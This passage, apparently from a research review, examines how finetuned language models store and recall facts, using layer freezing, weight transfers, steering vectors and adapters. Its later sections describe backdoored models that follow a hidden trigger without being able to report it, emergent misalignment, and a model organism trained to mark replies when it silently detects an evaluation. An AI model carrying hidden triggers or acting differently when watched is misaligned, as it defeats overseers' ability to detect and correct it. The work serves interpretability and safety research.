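| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, frozen during finetuning | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during finetuning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
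| All (no finetuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

When finetuning changed only the last eight layers, the model still stated John Doe's city perfectly but did badly on the city's language. It retrieved the city too late to have enough layers left for the next step, much like the models that memorised biomedical facts but couldn't chain them. But forcing the model to store the mayor facts late improved the implied answers, from 1.80 to 0.50, because the model has to identify the city before it can use what it learned about the mayor.

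Freezing layers shows where a model *can* store a fact, while resetting them shows where it did store the fact when every layer was free to change. After ordinary finetuning, resetting the first 24 layers worsened the rank of the city itself to 5.10, so the copy in the later layers was not very good on its own.

The language results suggest that models work out the implied answer when asked. Models that learned the city only in their late layers did not also learn the language, although those layers could presumably have stored "Japanese" as easily as "Tokyo". After ordinary finetuning, restoring the last eight layers to their original weights did not harm the implied answer, so anything those layers contributed came from pretraining. But neither experiment rules out that the first 24 layers wrote "Japanese" into the residual stream together with "Tokyo".

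### The order of learning, and a transplant

Feng and colleagues suggest how pretraining could build components that can use facts the model hasn't learned yet. When a model already knows a fact and reads a new sentence that follows from it, the model could memorise that sentence, but it could also learn to derive it from the fact in its weights. The derivation would then work for later facts stored in the same way.

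This predicts that the order of training matters. To test it, the researchers assigned an animal to each city and invented a rule that if "John Doe dax Tokyo" and Tokyo's animal was the tiger, then "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on such facts and their implications for 80 names, showing it every sentence eight times. One version learned the facts first, another learned the implications first, and a third learned both together. They then finetuned each version on "dax" facts about 20 new names and tested it on the "wug" implications.

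All three versions learned their training sentences, but the one that learned the implications first did much worse on the new names than the other two. It had presumably memorised the implications, since it hadn't yet learned the facts they follow from. Its performance on the new names still improved a little, which Feng and colleagues attribute to another mechanism that they haven't identified.

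The order effect doesn't show when the model combines the two facts. A model that already knows Tokyo's animal could, in principle, store a new person's animal while it is learning where that person belongs. The weight transfer is more informative. It has three ingredients:

1. Train a model on the original facts, giving weights *W*<sub>*F*</sub>, then continue on their implications, giving *W*<sub>*F*,Impl</sub>.
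2. Train another copy of the original model on different facts, which assign the same names to other cities, giving *W*<sub>*F*′</sub>.
3. Add the change from learning the implications to the second copy:

$$
W_{\text{graft}}=W_{F'}+\left(W_{F,\text{Impl}}-W_F\right)
$$

If that change contains a way of turning cities into animals, the combined model should give the animals implied by its *own* facts, which neither training run had shown it. As a control, the researchers transferred the change from a model that had learned the original implications without the facts. These are the mean ranks, again out of 20 answers:

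| Model | Implications of its own facts | Original implications | Its own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy, nothing added | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With the change from learning implications after facts | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| With the change from learning implications alone | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

A stored conclusion can't easily explain the 1.13. The second copy learned where each person belonged before it knew any city's animal, and the added change came from a model that had learned different facts. No training run had both premises available, so the combined model must have put them together while processing the prompt. This is perhaps the paper's most direct evidence that a model can work out an implication when asked, and it doesn't depend on finding a direction for Tokyo. The 3.30 shows that the added change also carried some memorised answers, so the two mechanisms coexist.

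The effects were weaker and less consistent in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. In those models the transfer also carried over the original implications. Even OLMo's results depended on the learning rate. It learned the facts equally well at 1e-5 and 3e-6, but did much worse on their implications at 1e-5. Two finetuned models that recite a fact equally well may therefore differ in whether they can work out its implications.

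### Conclusions written directly into the weights

A very simple model can acquire a conclusion without any intermediate step. In Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, this model is a transformer with one attention layer, one head and no feedforward blocks. It receives a person and a relation, such as "John Doe" and "speaks". If attention weights the two equally, the logit for an answer *a* is just

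$$
\text{logit}(a)=W(a,\text{John Doe})+W(a,\text{speaks})
$$

where each term is one entry of a matrix. The model has no later layer that could turn Tokyo into Japanese. If it answers "Japanese" for John Doe rather than another language, his own column in the matrix must favour Japanese.

Huang and colleagues trained this model on 80 people, with four people assigned to each of 20 pairs of a fact and an implication. The training data included both the fact and the implication for one person in each group, but only the fact for the other three. The model learned the missing implications perfectly when it stored *W* as a product of two matrices (as transformers do), but not when it stored *W* as a single matrix. Both versions can represent the same answers, so the difference comes from how they learn.

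A two-person example gives the idea. Alice appeared in training with Tokyo and Japanese, and John Doe only with Tokyo. A simplified version of the matrix looks like this, where *x* is the entry that no training example determines:

| | Alice | John Doe |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 1 | 1 |
| Japanese | 1 | *x* |

With a single matrix, gradient descent favours a small sum of squared entries, here 3 + *x*², so *x* stays at 0. With a product of two matrices, it favours a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which tends to be low when the columns are similar. Here the nuclear norm is about 2.24 at *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1, so John Doe's column becomes a copy of Alice's and the model stores that he speaks Japanese.

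This calculation does not depend on whether living in Tokyo is a good reason to speak Japanese. If Alice had appeared with Tokyo and the programming language Java, the model would have linked John Doe to Java in the same way. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that the same mechanism produces both valid implications and false associations.

They looked for both in five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each dataset matched five facts with five implications. The models learned the fact for every invented person but the implication for only 20% of them, about four people per pair. The researchers then ranked the right implication for everyone else among all ten facts and implications. With real pairs of cities and languages, the mean rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. With arbitrary pairings, such as a sport with a kind of music or a city with the wrong language, the mean rank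 was between 0.15 and 4.55.

Ranking the ten answers at random would give 4.5, and ranking the five implications first, but in random order, would give 2. Seventeen of the 20 results for arbitrary pairings were below 2, so most of the models learned the false rules, though often weakly. Qwen 2 did no better than chance when cities were paired with the wrong languages.

These experiments don't show that the larger models store conclusions the way the small one does. A model with many layers could learn "Tokyo goes with Java" as a rule and apply it when asked. The theory also requires some people to appear with both the fact and the implication, but OLMo worked out John Doe's language without any such examples in finetuning, so the connection between city and language must have come from pretraining.

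Evidence from larger models doesn't settle this either. According to *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), success on two-step questions correlates with a higher probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the first subject and the last relation, as in "John Doe speaks". This is consistent with a direct link between the subject and the answer, but also with the name automatically activating a representation of Tokyo, even when the prompt doesn't mention a city.

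### Active and inert facts

Whether a model can build on a fact seems to depend on how the model represents it, not just on whether the model can recall it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact "active" if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and "inert" if a model can recall it but can't generalise from it in a given task.

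To compare the two, they took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a city is in, and gave the answers arbitrary new labels. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They finetuned each model on sentences set in an invented novel, where the emblem of Paris shows a crab, without mentioning continents or the labelling rule. Then they asked about places outside the training set. A model that answers "crab" for Munich must have used something it already represented about Munich and Paris.

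The study covered 70 relations, from a company's headquarters to a town's population band, and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before finetuning, the researchers trained a linear probe to read each answer from the model's activation at the subject's name, reduced to 16 dimensions. They also measured how well the model could recall the answer when prompted. All the models learned the new labels perfectly for the subjects in the training set. Across relations, the correlations with accuracy on the remaining subjects were as follows, with the range covering the 11 models:

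| Predictor | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for the other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the linear probe | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall when prompted | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects, and how often those subjects occur in pretraining text.

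The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. A finetuned model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect put Munich in Asia. Of such errors, 21.5% matched one of the probe's three most likely answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. For the original model's own three most likely answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. So finetuning may attach the new label to information already readable at the name, without the model first recalling the continent as it would for a direct question.

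That is still a guess about mechanism, because Mehri and Schütze did not change any activations, and most of the errors have some other explanation. Their known facts also came from pretraining, whereas John Doe's city comes from finetuning. But the result suggests that if two Pangolin models both name German reliably, the one in which German is easier to read from the activations at Pangolin's name might be more likely to act on it.

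### What happens if Tokyo is removed

Ablating the intermediate entity, Tokyo, would test directly whether the model works out John Doe's language when asked. Replacing it with another city gives a more specific prediction than deleting it:

| Change at John Doe's name | Worked out when asked | Conclusion stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo deleted | A guess | "Japanese" | "Japanese", but less probable |
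| Tokyo replaced with Paris | "French" | "Japanese" | "French" and "Japanese" compete |

Because the fact may be stored in two places, the usual check of asking where John Doe lives is harder to interpret. If a researcher deleted Tokyo only in the early and middle layers, the model might still answer "Tokyo" from a late copy, even though it can't use that copy to work out the language. The researcher might then mistake a good result for a failed deletion and discard it. In this case, losing "Japanese" while keeping "Tokyo" would be evidence that the model needed the early copy to work out the language.

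The choice of cities also matters. In the OLMo experiment, each of the 20 cities had a different language, so a direction that separates Tokyo from Paris will probably separate Japanese from French as well. Deleting that direction might erase a stored fact about the language along with the city, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been working out the language from the city.

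Using two cities that share a language avoids this. If training placed John Doe in Madrid, the researcher could replace Madrid with Buenos Aires and ask about the language and the currency. A model that works out its answers should still give "Spanish" but switch from the euro to the peso, while a model with stored conclusions should still give "Spanish" and the euro. If the model no longer gives "Spanish", the replacement has damaged more than the fact about his city.

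*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) comes closest to this experiment. The new facts contradicted what the models had already learned, for instance by giving a person a different country of citizenship, and the test questions asked for something that followed, such as that country's head of state. After ordinary finetuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stated at least 97% of the new facts but answered only 30% of the 213 follow-up questions correctly. With their original facts, they had answered 51% to 54% of the equivalent questions correctly.

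Shi then took the original model's representation of the right country from a neutral sentence of the form "This is about Japan" and substituted it for the state at the end of the phrase that refers to the country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised accuracy from 0.21–0.28 to 0.35–0.55, depending on the model and training method. Substituting the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 0.20. The models could evidently take the second step when given the right country.

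The reverse test is closer to an ablation. Shi trained more models with an extra loss term that made the state at that phrase resemble the original model's representation of the new country. These models answered 51–53% of the same questions correctly. When Shi put the *old* country back into that state, accuracy fell to 12–31%, so most of the correct answers depended on the intermediate country rather than being stored conclusions.

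This result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary finetuning, because the extra loss had trained the models to represent the country in the same place where Shi later replaced it. The old country also suggests a wrong answer, which could outweigh a stored right one, so the drop may overstate how much the models relied on the new country. The study is a single-author preprint, and nobody has repeated it yet.

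Ordinary finetuning looks much worse in Shi's results than in the OLMo ranks of 0.00, partly because ranking Japanese above 19 other languages is easier than writing the right answer with no list of options. In a test with invented people, where the models had no earlier version of the facts to overcome, ordinarily finetuned Llama and Qwen models wrote the right answer to 17% and 11% of two-step questions. When the question named the intermediate entity, they answered about two-thirds correctly.

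A model may also switch from stored answers to worked-out ones during training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on single facts and some two-step chains about invented entities. They then replaced the intermediate entity's state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different fact. This swap should not affect a model that works out its answer from the entity.

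Early in training, the models answered their training chains correctly but usually failed when the state was replaced, so their answers depended on the particular chain. Later they still answered correctly after the replacement, and at about the same time they began to answer new chains. Replacing the state with noise reduced accuracy, which confirms that the models were using the state.

Even then, the models never learned to complete chains whose second fact had appeared in training only by itself. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the upper layers had never been trained to look up that fact from an internal state. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers can find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. So if replacing Tokyo with Paris doesn't produce "French", the model may have stored the answer, or its later layers may be unable to use Paris when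 it is supplied as an internal state. Making the same replacement in a model that learned "John Doe lives in Paris" would help to distinguish these cases.

### From a city's language to a chatbot's

The best-supported account of John Doe's language is that finetuning stores the city in the weights, and the model recalls it when asked and combines it with knowledge it already had. The same account could apply to Pangolin. Pretraining text often describes how someone speaks and then quotes them, so a model may already have components that turn "answers in German" into German sentences, in which case finetuning would only need to supply the description.

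The comparison with GPT-3 suggests that it is harder to get a model to behave as a description implies than to give a factual answer. Feng and colleagues trained OLMo eight times on a single wording of each fact, and it ranked the implied languages perfectly. Berglund and colleagues saw no clear change in GPT-3's behaviour after 300 repetitions. Differences in models and scoring may explain part of this, but the components that derive behaviour from a description may also be less reliable than those that derive a language from a city.

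Demonstrations for other chatbots also improved GPT-3's behaviour. GPT-3 may have learned from them to act on stored descriptions, much as OLMo learned to derive animals from cities. But it might equally have linked each description directly to its behaviour, as the one-layer model did.

Pangolin also lacks a convenient intermediate entity. Tokyo and Japanese are different things, so a researcher can change one and watch the other, but "German" is both the content of the fact and the language of the reply. When the prompt names only the company, Latent AI, the chatbot's name is an intermediate step. Replacing Pangolin with Heron inside the model would test whether the model identifies the chatbot before choosing a language, but not whether it gets from the name to German through a recalled fact or a learned habit.

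The weight transfer would avoid this problem because it changes the facts without editing the activations. A researcher could train one copy of a model on documents that say Pangolin answers in German and Heron in French, and then on demonstrations of both. A second copy would learn the documents with the languages swapped. Adding the weight change produced by the demonstrations to the second copy's weights would then distinguish the two explanations. If the second copy answers as Pangolin in French, it is using what it learned from its own documents, but if it answers in German, the demonstrations have instilled a habit that no longer depends on the documents.

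## Behaviour produced by a general shift or a trigger instead of a recalled fact

Finetuning might push the model in the same direction on every prompt, for example towards German in general. The model would then not have learned anything specific about Pangolin, which both recall at inference and learning during finetuning require. Or finetuning might teach a rule with a condition, such as "Pangolin answers in German when the user seems to be a tourist". A researcher who changes whether the condition holds will change the behaviour, and could mistake this for evidence that the model recalls the rule.

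### Learning from choices and clues

The clearest evidence for a general shift comes from Wang and colleagues, who finetuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

| Task | Training examples | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe | Choices between two unlabelled options, always the risky one or always the safe one | Whether the model is risky or cautious |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when the prompt contains a trigger, and safe ones otherwise | Whether the model has a backdoor |
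| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities | Which city it is, and facts about it |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random six-letter name | What the function does, in words and code |

The last two tasks come from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which studied whether a model could reconstruct censored information from hints scattered across its training data.

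The training text doesn't state the conclusion in any of the four tasks. The model is trained on choices or partial clues and has to produce a description, whereas the Pangolin model is trained on a description and has to produce the behaviour. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about declarative text.

### Nearly the same vector at every token

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the feedforward blocks of either every layer or a single layer. The single-layer adapters did at least as well on every task except the backdoor, where both kinds failed the test. With adapters in every layer, the model learned almost nothing usable in the Locations and Functions tests, probably because it overfitted. The simple mechanism they found therefore applies to models with an adapter in only one layer, such as layer 22 for risk and layer 15 for Tokyo.

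For each task except the backdoor, they compared the vectors that the adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. The cosine similarity of each pair almost always had an absolute value close to 1, which means the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction or nearly opposite directions.

A high absolute cosine similarity doesn't quite establish that the adapter adds a constant vector, because the measure ignores length and gives opposite vectors a score of 1. An adapter that added 5 units of a German direction at Pangolin's name and subtracted 5 at Heron's would score 1 even though it works as a switch between languages.

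To test whether the variation mattered, the researchers averaged the adapter's directions over 20 tokens, scaled the average to a typical length, and replaced the adapter with this fixed vector. On the Functions task, the vector matched the adapter in some early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. In the model trained to choose safe options, the words the vector made most likely included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet". The equivalent words for Tokyo were meaningless.

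They also froze the model and trained vectors from scratch. On the three tasks other than the backdoor, these vectors did as well as the adapters or better. The researchers added the vector at the last token before the answer for the risk task, and only at the codename for Locations and Functions.

In the Locations experiment, the researchers added the vector only at the codename, so they chose where it would take effect. A vector that makes the model treat "City 12345" as Tokyo only at that name resembles a fact retrieved at its subject. The risk vector is a better example of a general shift.

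Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already has representations of concepts such as caution or Tokyo, and that other parts of the model use them. Finetuning then only has to push the activations towards the right concept. This would explain why training a model on choices also changes how it describes itself.

### The vector a researcher would not have guessed

If finetuning makes "City 12345" stand for London, the obvious vector to add is the activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345", and adding it works in early layers. But the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference. Vectors trained on the same function with different random seeds also had low similarity with each other.

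Very different vectors can evidently produce similar behaviour. A researcher who computed the obvious difference vector and projected it out would leave most of the learned vector in place. The model would still treat the codename as London, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a representation of London.

Results from other models suggest that the random seed matters less. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector for each layer and added it at every token, for nine behaviours in 18 models. These vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with the constant part of separately trained LoRA adapters, compared with 0.07 for an adapter with random weights. Averaging the vectors from two seeds, in various proportions, also preserved nearly all of the behaviour. The difference may come from the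 tasks or from where the researchers added the vectors. A researcher should still measure the vector in the model under study rather than assume it matches one from another training run.

### Adapters in every layer

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether a constant vector explains ordinary LoRA adapters, which act on every layer. For each weight matrix, they split the adapter's output into its average over prompts and a remainder that varies from prompt to prompt. They then kept only the average or only the remainder.

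One of their behaviours was answering in French. They asked each model for French in the system prompt, then trained it on its own answers with that instruction removed. The average alone preserved 99% of the increase in French replies, while the remainder alone preserved 16% (medians over training runs). So nearly the same shift on every prompt is enough to produce a language habit learned from demonstrations, and most of the habit depends on that shift.

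Training didn't require these adapters to be selective, because every training prompt called for French. A model that answers in German as Pangolin and in French as Heron has to distinguish between the two, so a push towards German on every prompt can't fully explain its behaviour.

A constant vector can still contain information about particular inputs. In another of Gröger and colleagues' tasks, the model had to answer with the word that an arbitrary 26-entry table assigned to the input's first letter. The average part of the adapter preserved 64% of the gain, the lowest of any of their tasks. But when they trained constant vectors directly on this task, the model did as well as with LoRA. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for all the layers contain 100,352 numbers, so they can easily hold a small table, though the frozen model has to select the right entry.

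Finetuning could store the facts that Pangolin goes with German and Heron with French by adding the same vectors on every prompt. The model would still recall the language at inference when it saw the name, so finding that finetuning adds a constant doesn't settle whether the model recalls a fact.

Gröger and colleagues trained models on demonstrations and answers to set tasks, so their results also may not fully apply to models trained on documents. Models trained on documents show a constant difference from their base models, but much of it is the topic trace described earlier, which can shrink while the fact remains.

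### A fact, a concept, or everything finetuning taught

Suppose finetuning adds *c* units of a unit vector *v* to the base model's activation at some layer:

$$
h_{\text{finetuned}}=h_{\text{base}}+c\,v
$$

Subtracting *cv* restores the base model's activation, while projecting out *v* also removes the component the base model already had along *v*. If the base model had 3 units along *v* and finetuning added 2, subtraction leaves 3 and projection leaves none. When *v* is a direction for caution, projection may remove the caution the model had before finetuning.

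For Pangolin, three questions would help to identify what a projection has removed:

| What the direction carried | Can it name Pangolin's language? | Can it name Pangolin's maker? | Can it write German on request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact about Pangolin's language | No | Yes | Yes |
| The concept of German | No | Yes | No |
| Everything finetuning taught | No | No | Yes |

The researcher should also project the same direction out of the base model. If the base model loses its German too, the direction is not specific to what finetuning added.

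In practice, the results will be less clear-cut. Gröger and colleagues tried several ways of removing the constant part from adapters trained on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks. Subtracting a single average at every position preserved 61% of the gain from finetuning. Subtracting separate averages for the last token and for earlier tokens preserved 84%. Deleting that direction from everything the adapter added preserved 75%. Yet the constant part alone was enough for 85% of the gain, so much of what these adapters taught must be available through either the constant part or the rest.

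The risky-or-safe task raises a different problem because the same vector changes both the model's choices and its description of itself. Deleting the vector should stop the model from choosing risky options and from calling itself risky. With Pangolin, losing both the German replies and the answer "German" would be evidence for recall. The same pattern is not good evidence here, because this model never learned a statement about its attitude to risk, and its choices need not depend on retrieving one. The vector could change both the choices and the self-description by making the concept of risk more active in general.

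The analogous vector in the Pangolin model would push it towards German whenever it processes the name. The model might say "German" when someone asks about the language and write German when someone asks for a reply, without either behaviour depending on the other. Whether the vector counts as the fact or as a general shift is partly a matter of definition. It carries enough of the content to count as the fact if it also lets the model recommend Pangolin to a customer who reads only German, but is better described as a general shift if it only makes German words more likely.

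### Blocking a direction during training

Researchers can also block a direction during training to see whether the behaviour still forms without it. Ablating the direction in a finished model instead tests whether the model still uses it.

In one of the tests closest to this idea, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to give bad advice on one subject makes it behave badly on others. They cite "concept ablation fine-tuning", by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), as a related approach. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and identified 20 internal features that could both induce the wider misbehaviour and reverse it. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty:

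$$
L=L_{\text{finetuning}}+\lambda L_{\text{block}}
$$

The penalty is the square of any rise above the base model's value for features that misalignment increases, and the square of any fall below it for features that misalignment decreases. Changes in the opposite direction are not penalised. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's responses on unrelated subjects were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of responses were then incoherent. Training only the layers up to the blocked one gave a similar reduction with little incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalising random features was much less effective.

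The misbehaviour gradually returned with longer training, even with strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features at the same layer that could influence it, and penalising these too kept it lower. They also copied the base model's activations at that layer into the retrained model as it wrote each token, which eliminated the misbehaviour. The retrained model had apparently come to produce the misbehaviour through features other than the original 20, but still through the same layer.

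So if a behaviour forms while a direction is blocked, a model trained without the block may still have learned it through that direction. If the behaviour doesn't form, the block may only have delayed it. Here too, the models learned from demonstrations.

For Pangolin, a researcher could train the model on English documents about the chatbot while penalising increases in activation along a direction that makes the base model write German. The researcher would then test the model without the penalty. If the model could name Pangolin's language and also replied in German, that would favour recall, because training had not needed to strengthen that direction on the documents. But the penalty acts only on activations while the model processes the documents, so training could still change the weights in ways that increase German only when the model replies to a user.

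A vector that reproduces a behaviour may not explain how finetuning spread it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared finetuning different groups of layers with adding vectors at different layers. Unsafe behaviour generally spread less to other subjects when finetuning changed deeper layers, but adding vectors at deeper layers produced no such trend.

### How a constant vector can respond to a trigger

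A vector that is the same on every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. In the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues trained a vector that they always added at the last token. The model still chose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones when it was absent, with about 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

Their explanation relies on how attention selects information. Each token produces a key, and the current token produces a query. The dot product of the query with each key helps determine how much the current token takes from each position. Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector *v* to the current activation changes the query to

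$$
q' = W_Q(h+v)=W_Qh+W_Qv
$$

where *W*<sub>*Q*</sub> is the matrix that produces queries. The added term *W*<sub>*Q*</sub>*v* is constant, but it matters only if the prompt contains a key that matches it.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, including the trigger, and all ten initially have an attention score of 0, so each receives 10% of the attention. If the new query raises the trigger's score to 4, the trigger receives about 86%. On a prompt without the trigger, no score rises, so the attention doesn't change. If the information at the trigger favours risk, the model will choose the risky option only when the trigger is present.

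Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the base model's queries at the last token while leaving the added vector in place. When they restored the queries in all layers, the trigger no longer worked. This suggests that the vector acts by changing which tokens the model attends to, but it doesn't establish that the information drawn from those tokens favours risk. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

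Constant vectors don't always work this way. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that change whether a model refuses requests. Preventing the vectors from changing any attention scores reduced their effectiveness by only 8.83% across three model families. The vectors mostly changed the information that attention passed on, rather than which tokens it came from. Perhaps a backdoor needs the queries because the model has to find a trigger, which a general push towards refusal doesn't require.

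The backdoor result is also a failure of generalisation, and it shows that a model can follow a conditional rule almost perfectly without being able to describe it. The finetuned models acted correctly on the trigger but could not report that they had a backdoor, and they scored below the original model on the reporting test. Adapters failed in the same way, so the failure is not evidence of a limit specific to constant vectors.

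For Pangolin, a similar vector could make the model detect the chatbot's name. Restoring the base model's queries would then stop the German replies, but this could happen whether the name triggered recall of a stored fact or led directly to German. The result would therefore show how the model detects the name, but not whether it then recalls a fact.

### A marker for evaluations

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a larger example of a conditional rule, taught first through declarative text. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models print a section sign (§) in their replies whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it on demonstrations in a separate stage.

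They then tested the final model with different system prompts. One told it that it was an X100 model, and others added that it was or was not undergoing evaluation. These are the percentages of replies that contained the marker:

| Prompts | No system prompt | X100 | X100, being evaluated | X100, not being evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 90.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
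| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 60.6 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 7.7 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |
| Simulated workplace dilemmas (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The original Qwen model printed the marker in fewer than 1% of its replies on every set of prompts. After training, one sentence could make the model print the marker in almost every reply to harmful requests, or almost never do so on knowledge questions. The final model responds to whether it is being evaluated, not only to the question's format.

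If a model stops printing § when told that it isn't being evaluated, this does not show that it had been recalling the rule "X100 models print § when evaluated". The marker would disappear if the model retrieved the rule each time, because the rule's condition no longer holds. It would also disappear if training had tied recognising an evaluation directly to the marker. In both cases, the researcher has changed the trigger but not the rule.

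Training on demonstrations also makes it unclear where the behaviour came from. The researchers first trained the model on 5,000 example replies, which included the marker when answering benchmark questions and omitted it when answering ordinary users. They then used about 32,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In half of the pairs, the rejected reply wrongly omitted or included the marker. Some of the demonstrations used the system prompt that tells the model it is being evaluated, so the prompt's large effect may come partly from direct training on it.

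Two results suggest that the demonstrations mattered, though neither is conclusive. First, the model printed the marker on 90.8% of the knowledge questions even without a system prompt identifying it as an X100. It may have learned from the documents that it was an X100, but the demonstrations also included prompts that didn't mention X100. Second, the model hardly ever printed the marker on the workplace dilemmas, even when the prompt said that it was being evaluated. A model that simply retrieved the rule and accepted that statement should have printed the marker there too. The researchers point out that the dilemma prompts look very different from the ones in the demonstrations.

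Before the demonstrations, the model's written reasoning partly showed what the documents had taught it. The model could already print the marker, and it often discussed whether to print it and whether it was being evaluated. A count on eight sets of prompts found the section sign in 56% of its reasoning. The model seems to recall the rule at inference, since it states the rule and considers whether it applies. However, a model can write out a rule without its reply depending on that rule, so an intervention would still be needed to test whether it does.

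The later training was designed to discourage this discussion, and the sign then appeared in only about 0.5% of the final model's reasoning. The final model's marker rates could mean either that it retrieves the rule silently or that the demonstrations replaced retrieval with a habit.

### Removing the rule while keeping the trigger

To test recall, a researcher would have to keep the model's recognition of the evaluation intact and remove only the rule. The two deletions lead to different predictions:

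| Deleted while the prompt says that the model is being evaluated | "Are you being evaluated?" | "What do X100 models print when evaluated?" | Marker, if the model recalls the rule | Marker, if it has learned a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the evaluation | The model cannot say | § | Absent | Absent |
| The rule | Yes | The model cannot say | Absent | Present |

Only the second row distinguishes between the explanations. For Pangolin, the corresponding mistake is to delete the chatbot's name instead of its language. But a name occupies a known position in the prompt, while a model may infer an evaluation from many small cues. In the marker study, attempts to detect this recognition from activations had limited success. The best linear probe just before the model's reasoning had a median score of 0.66 over four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes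 came from the original Qwen model, so other probes might work better, but a researcher can't assume that the recognition lies along a single direction that is easy to find.

The rule may be easier to isolate. A researcher could train two copies of the model on documents that differ only in the marker, § in one set and ¶ in the other, and stop before any demonstrations. The difference between the copies' activations on the same evaluation prompt would leave out most of what they share, including the recognition that they are being evaluated. To avoid capturing only the choice of output symbol, the researcher would measure the difference before the reply begins and check that it also affects answers to questions about the rule. Patching this difference from the second copy into the first should then change § to ¶ if the model recalls the rule, while a model with a stored habit should keep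 printing §.
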